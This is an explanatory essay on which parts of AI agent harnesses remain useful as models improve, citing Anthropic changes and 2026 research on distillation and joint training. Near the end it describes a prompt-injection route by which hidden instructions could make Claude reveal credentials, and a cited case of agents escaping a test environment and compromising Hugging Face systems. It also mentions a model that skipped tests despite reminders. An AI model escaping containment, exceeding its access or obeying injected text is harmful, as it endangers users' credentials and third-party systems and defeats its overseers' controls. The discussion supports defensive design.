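A harness can take a lot of work to build and still lose its value if the next model works as well without it. Many parts of a harness make up for something the current model does badly, and developers often find that a new model no longer has the problem. Other parts give the model information it couldn't otherwise have, or limit what it can do.

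### The context resets that Anthropic removed

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early when it was near its context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone wasn't enough to stop this, so Anthropic added context resets. The resets worked, but they made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and slowed each run.

The habit was gone when Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, which made the resets "dead weight", in Anthropic's words. Its later three-agent harness dropped them and ran the agents in one continuous session, but still needed automatic compaction to handle the long history.

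Rajasekaran, the engineer who built that three-agent harness, then tried to simplify it. The first attempt cut it drastically, and the results no longer matched the original's, so Rajasekaran switched to removing one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the division into stages, kept the planner, and had the evaluator check the work only at the end. Rajasekaran based these decisions on watching individual runs, not on measured success rates, and concluded that better models shift the useful harness designs towards harder tasks rather than reducing their number.

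Anthropic later made a much larger cut. It reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations (*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026). The old prompt told the model to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. This was sometimes bad advice, but Anthropic accepted it because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code. Anthropic also deleted instructions that it had repeated for the benefit of older models, and examples of tool use, which limited what newer models tried.

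The 80% figure probably overstates how much the models had learned to do without help, because some of the text was only moved. For instance, the instructions for reviewing code are now in separate files that the model opens when it needs them. Coding evaluations could also miss the effect of deleting a rule that prevents a rare disaster. If deleting a rule caused the model to destroy important files once in 2,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks would have a 78% chance of showing no problem.

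### The argument that models absorb their harnesses

*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026), a guest article for Latent.Space, describes a cycle in which developers train a model inside a harness, the model learns to do what part of the harness did, and the developers delete that part. OpenAI, for example, presented GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind expects models to absorb most of today's harnesses within about 12 months, according to *Day 29｜番外篇：Harness 接下來會往哪走？* (davimperiald, 2026).

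If McAteer and Kilpatrick are right, an elaborate harness should help less as models improve. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Model* (2026) by running ten open-weight models in both the minimal mini-swe-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was only 0.6 points.

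But the pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a whole program from scratch. There, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may depend less on the harness for repair tasks because developers trained them heavily on such tasks. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a similar result by Starace, who compared five models in three harnesses on GAIA. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness, but the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions.

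*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides the best evidence for absorption on long tasks. In the study, agents had 24 hours to build machine-learning systems for past Kaggle competitions. Harnesses for this work often choose which earlier solution to improve next, or divide the work among several agents. Many were designed for models that could only write a script and wait for the harness to run it.

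Letting the model run commands and edit files itself had by far the largest effect. After that, no search method was significantly better than another, and using several agents didn't help. On 14 of the tasks, the medal rate was 55.7% for one agent and 33.3% for three agents that shared a machine and could message one another. With GLM 5.2, a single long session with a few simple tools earned a medal in 62.5% of 30 competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of four specialised harnesses.

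That result may not apply to weaker models. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the specialised harnesses scored higher on average than the single session, though the difference could be due to chance. The single session also cost more in tokens, about $12 per run compared with $2 for one of the specialised harnesses, because it kept resending a growing history. A harness can therefore still save money after the model no longer needs it to succeed.

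### A harness that a same-sized model could not learn

Training doesn't always transfer a harness's benefit to the model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) used a form of distillation in which a model in a harness teaches a student model of the same size. They recorded every call the teacher made and trained the student to write out the whole process in a single answer.

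Their most realistic test used competition mathematics. Without a harness, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of 500 problems. The largest version of the harness raised this to 43.6% by organising 85 calls to the model in a tree. For each problem, 64 calls attempted a solution independently, 16 calls each wrote a new solution based on four of those attempts, four calls did the same with the 16 new solutions, and a last call gave the final answer.

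The student levelled off near 36%, about two fifths of the harness's gain. It recovered most of the gain from small trees, but larger trees improved only the teacher. Training more of the student's parameters added at most 2.2 points. A student with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion overtook the teacher. However, larger models are usually better at mathematics to begin with, so this one may not have needed to learn everything the harness did.

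Gai and colleagues also trained tiny models, with about 680,000 parameters, to write matching brackets and to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The harnesses let these models search and backtrack. Students of the same size still performed much worse than their teachers, even with more examples or longer training. Larger students came closer to their teachers' performance and sometimes exceeded it.

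These small experiments are weaker evidence about what models can learn, because much of the performance came from the harness. In one Sokoban test, the harness ran a standard search algorithm that could have solved the puzzle without the model, which only reduced the number of moves to consider. In other tests, a verifier provided information that the student didn't have when working alone.

Gai and colleagues also tried a simpler harness, which deletes the last four brackets when a verifier finds a mistake and lets the model rewrite them. They report that a same-sized student can match this harness on familiar strings, but the model already got 94.7% of those right without it, so there was little left to learn. On strings with an unfamiliar mix of brackets, the model scored 65.0% alone and 87.3% in the harness with a perfect verifier. The best student trained on the harness's records reached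 only 68.0%.

### The theorem and its limits

Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem about finding a path through a graph. The problem is like working out whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. Checking whether a street leads directly from one junction to another is easy. A harness can use the model only for these checks and keep its own list of which junctions it has reached. On a map with 1,000 junctions, this takes at most a million checks and a list of 1,000 yes-or-no entries.

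A student without the harness has to answer the whole question itself, and its input passes through the same number of layers however large the map is. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems without becoming unreasonably large.

Path-finding belongs to another class, NL, which contains the problems a program can solve with lucky guesses while remembering only a few positions in its input. On the map, the program would remember the current junction and guess the next street. Path-finding is one of the hardest problems in NL, because a simple conversion turns any other NL problem into it. If a fixed-depth student could find paths on every map, all of NL would lie inside TC⁰. The theorem assumes that it does not (NL ⊄ TC⁰), which is widely believed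 but unproved. Under this assumption, no fixed-depth student can answer correctly for every map.

The student's abilities stay within TC⁰ even if it writes out a short chain of reasoning, as long as the number of reasoning tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*. With two possible tokens and log₂ *n* steps, there are only *n* possible chains, and a circuit can check them all at once with two extra layers.

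The theorem applies only to a fixed-depth model with very short reasoning. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ *n* is about 20, but current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. A model that can reason for long enough could write out the search in its reasoning. In an arithmetic test with 20 steps per problem, Gai and colleagues' student model matched the harness once they trained it to write out at least 19 of the steps. A deeper model can also do more in one pass, and even a limited model may find paths on every map it is given in practice.

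The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect that repeated calls and a stored record of progress will remain useful. An agent's basic loop already provides both, so the theorem doesn't justify keeping any particular workflow.

### Learning from a harness and keeping a simple one

A model can learn a lot from an elaborate harness without getting larger, as long as it still has a basic one. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed specialised harnesses for spreadsheet work, using apps and planning chemical reactions. They converted each harness into guidance for a second agent, which checked the student model's actions and corrected them if necessary before the basic harness carried them out. The student then trained on the corrected runs.

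Before training, the student, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 23.3% of tasks in mini-swe-agent and 41.7% in the specialised harnesses. After training, it succeeded in 44.3% in mini-swe-agent alone and used 27% to 86% fewer tokens, depending on the type of task. The 2.6-point improvement on its earlier score in the specialised harnesses could be luck, but the student had clearly learned most of what they provided.

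This doesn't contradict Gai and colleagues' findings. Their student had to do the work of up to 85 calls in one answer, while Ye and colleagues' student could still run commands and see the results over many turns. Ye and colleagues' student also learned how to do particular kinds of work, rather than how to carry out a huge search all at once.

Once a model has learned to work without a harness, putting the harness back can make the model perform worse. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a model that learned to compare possible criminal charges in legal problems. When the model was put back in its old harness, the harness retrieved similar cases that often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge.

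### Training a model and its harness together

Developers can also change the model and harness together. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B on programming tasks. As the model trained, another model looked for recurring problems in its attempts and proposed new tools or hooks (automatic messages triggered by the agent's actions). The training system tested each proposal with the current model and kept it if the pass rate or the share of attempts useful for training rose and neither fell.

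During training, the model also received written hints that explained how to approach a repair without giving the answer. The table shows average success rates on three versions of SWE-bench. None of the agents had hints during the test.

| What the developers changed | Harness in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | mini-swe-agent | 31.1% |
| Model | mini-swe-agent | 35.3% |
| Model | OpenHands | 39.0% |
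| Model, with hints | mini-swe-agent | 38.3% |
| Harness first, then model with hints | new harness | 41.7% |
| Model with hints and harness together | new harness | 44.9% |

The model kept the benefit of the hints after they were removed, but taking the new tools and hooks out of the final agent lowered its success rate by up to 7.7 points.

Joint training can make a harness more valuable to its owner, because a competitor that copies the code doesn't get the model that learned to use it. It can also make the model work less well in other harnesses. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) describes training a model on attempts from several harnesses to reduce this dependence. The model improved modestly in those harnesses, but not significantly in one it hadn't trained with.

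The size of this advantage is uncertain. Tang and colleagues compared their full harness only with a stripped-down version, so a competitor's good harness might suit the trained model nearly as well. Owning both the model and the harness also doesn't guarantee the best combination, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored much higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in an outside harness than in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

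A harness may also keep its customers even if it no longer improves the model's results, simply because switching is hard. *The best way to define a harness is as a "situated agent"* (2026) points out that one programmer can easily switch from Claude Code to Codex, but that switching is much harder for an organisation that has set up shared rules and environments around its agents.

### What is likely to last

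General advice in prompts is probably the least durable part of a harness. Both Anthropic's shorter system prompt and the hints in Tang and colleagues' experiment suggest that models can learn it. Such advice tends to build up because developers often respond to a failure by adding a rule, as *Agent Harness Engineering* describes. But developers still have to give the model facts about a particular project, such as the online shop's rule about charging postage to certain islands, because it would not learn them from general training.

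Planning aids also seem likely to become less useful. In Hu and colleagues' tests on ProgramBench, a to-do list gave only small gains with the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. General subagents for tasks such as design and testing made results worse, while subagents built for the benchmark's specific needs raised scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. A written specification can still help if it records what the user wants. Anthropic's planner mostly invents these details from a short request, so a better model may eventually do this without a separate planner.

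Context management will probably remain necessary even as the methods change. McAteer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and added compaction. But on ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues found that compressing the context lowered scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The agents also took far fewer steps, so some of the loss may be because they stopped sooner. Models may learn to decide what to keep in context, but the harness still has to store the rest.

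Access to tools will last because a model can't open a file or run a program by itself. The design of the tools is less certain to last. In Hu and colleagues' tests, adding separate tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files improved scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points, although the models could already do this through the command line. That advantage could shrink as models get better at using the command line.

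Verifiers are likely to last when they provide information from outside the model, such as whether a program runs. Tang and colleagues' model ran fewer tests as training went on, even though it had a testing tool and received reminders. They fixed this by making the tool that prepares the final change run the tests automatically. A separate model that judges the work is easier to do without, as Anthropic found with its evaluator on simpler tasks. Even when a model is very reliable, a customer needs an independent way to check its work. davimperiald therefore advises companies to keep control of the tests that determine when a job is done.

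Harnesses will need to save state as long as models retain nothing between calls, but models need less help deciding what to save as they improve. Anthropic compared the notes that Claude models wrote while playing a Pokémon game. An earlier model recorded simple facts, such as that a caterpillar Pokémon was poisonous. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including lessons from its own failures. Anthropic's hosted agents also save an event log, so if the harness crashes, a new one can continue from the last recorded event.

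Permissions are the part of a harness that a better model is least able to replace. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted service, the code Claude wrote ran in the same place as users' access credentials, so an attacker could hide instructions in text that Claude read and get it to reveal the credentials. Anthropic considered limiting what the credentials could be used for, but this would have relied on Claude being unable to do much with them, an assumption that becomes less safe as Claude improves. Instead, it moved the credentials out of the code's reach.

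A model might learn to follow permission rules reliably, but a rule that depends on the model's cooperation can't stop the model from breaking it. Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) argue in *Agent harness engineering* that the surrounding infrastructure should enforce such rules. They cite a July 2026 case in which a leading AI company's agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems.
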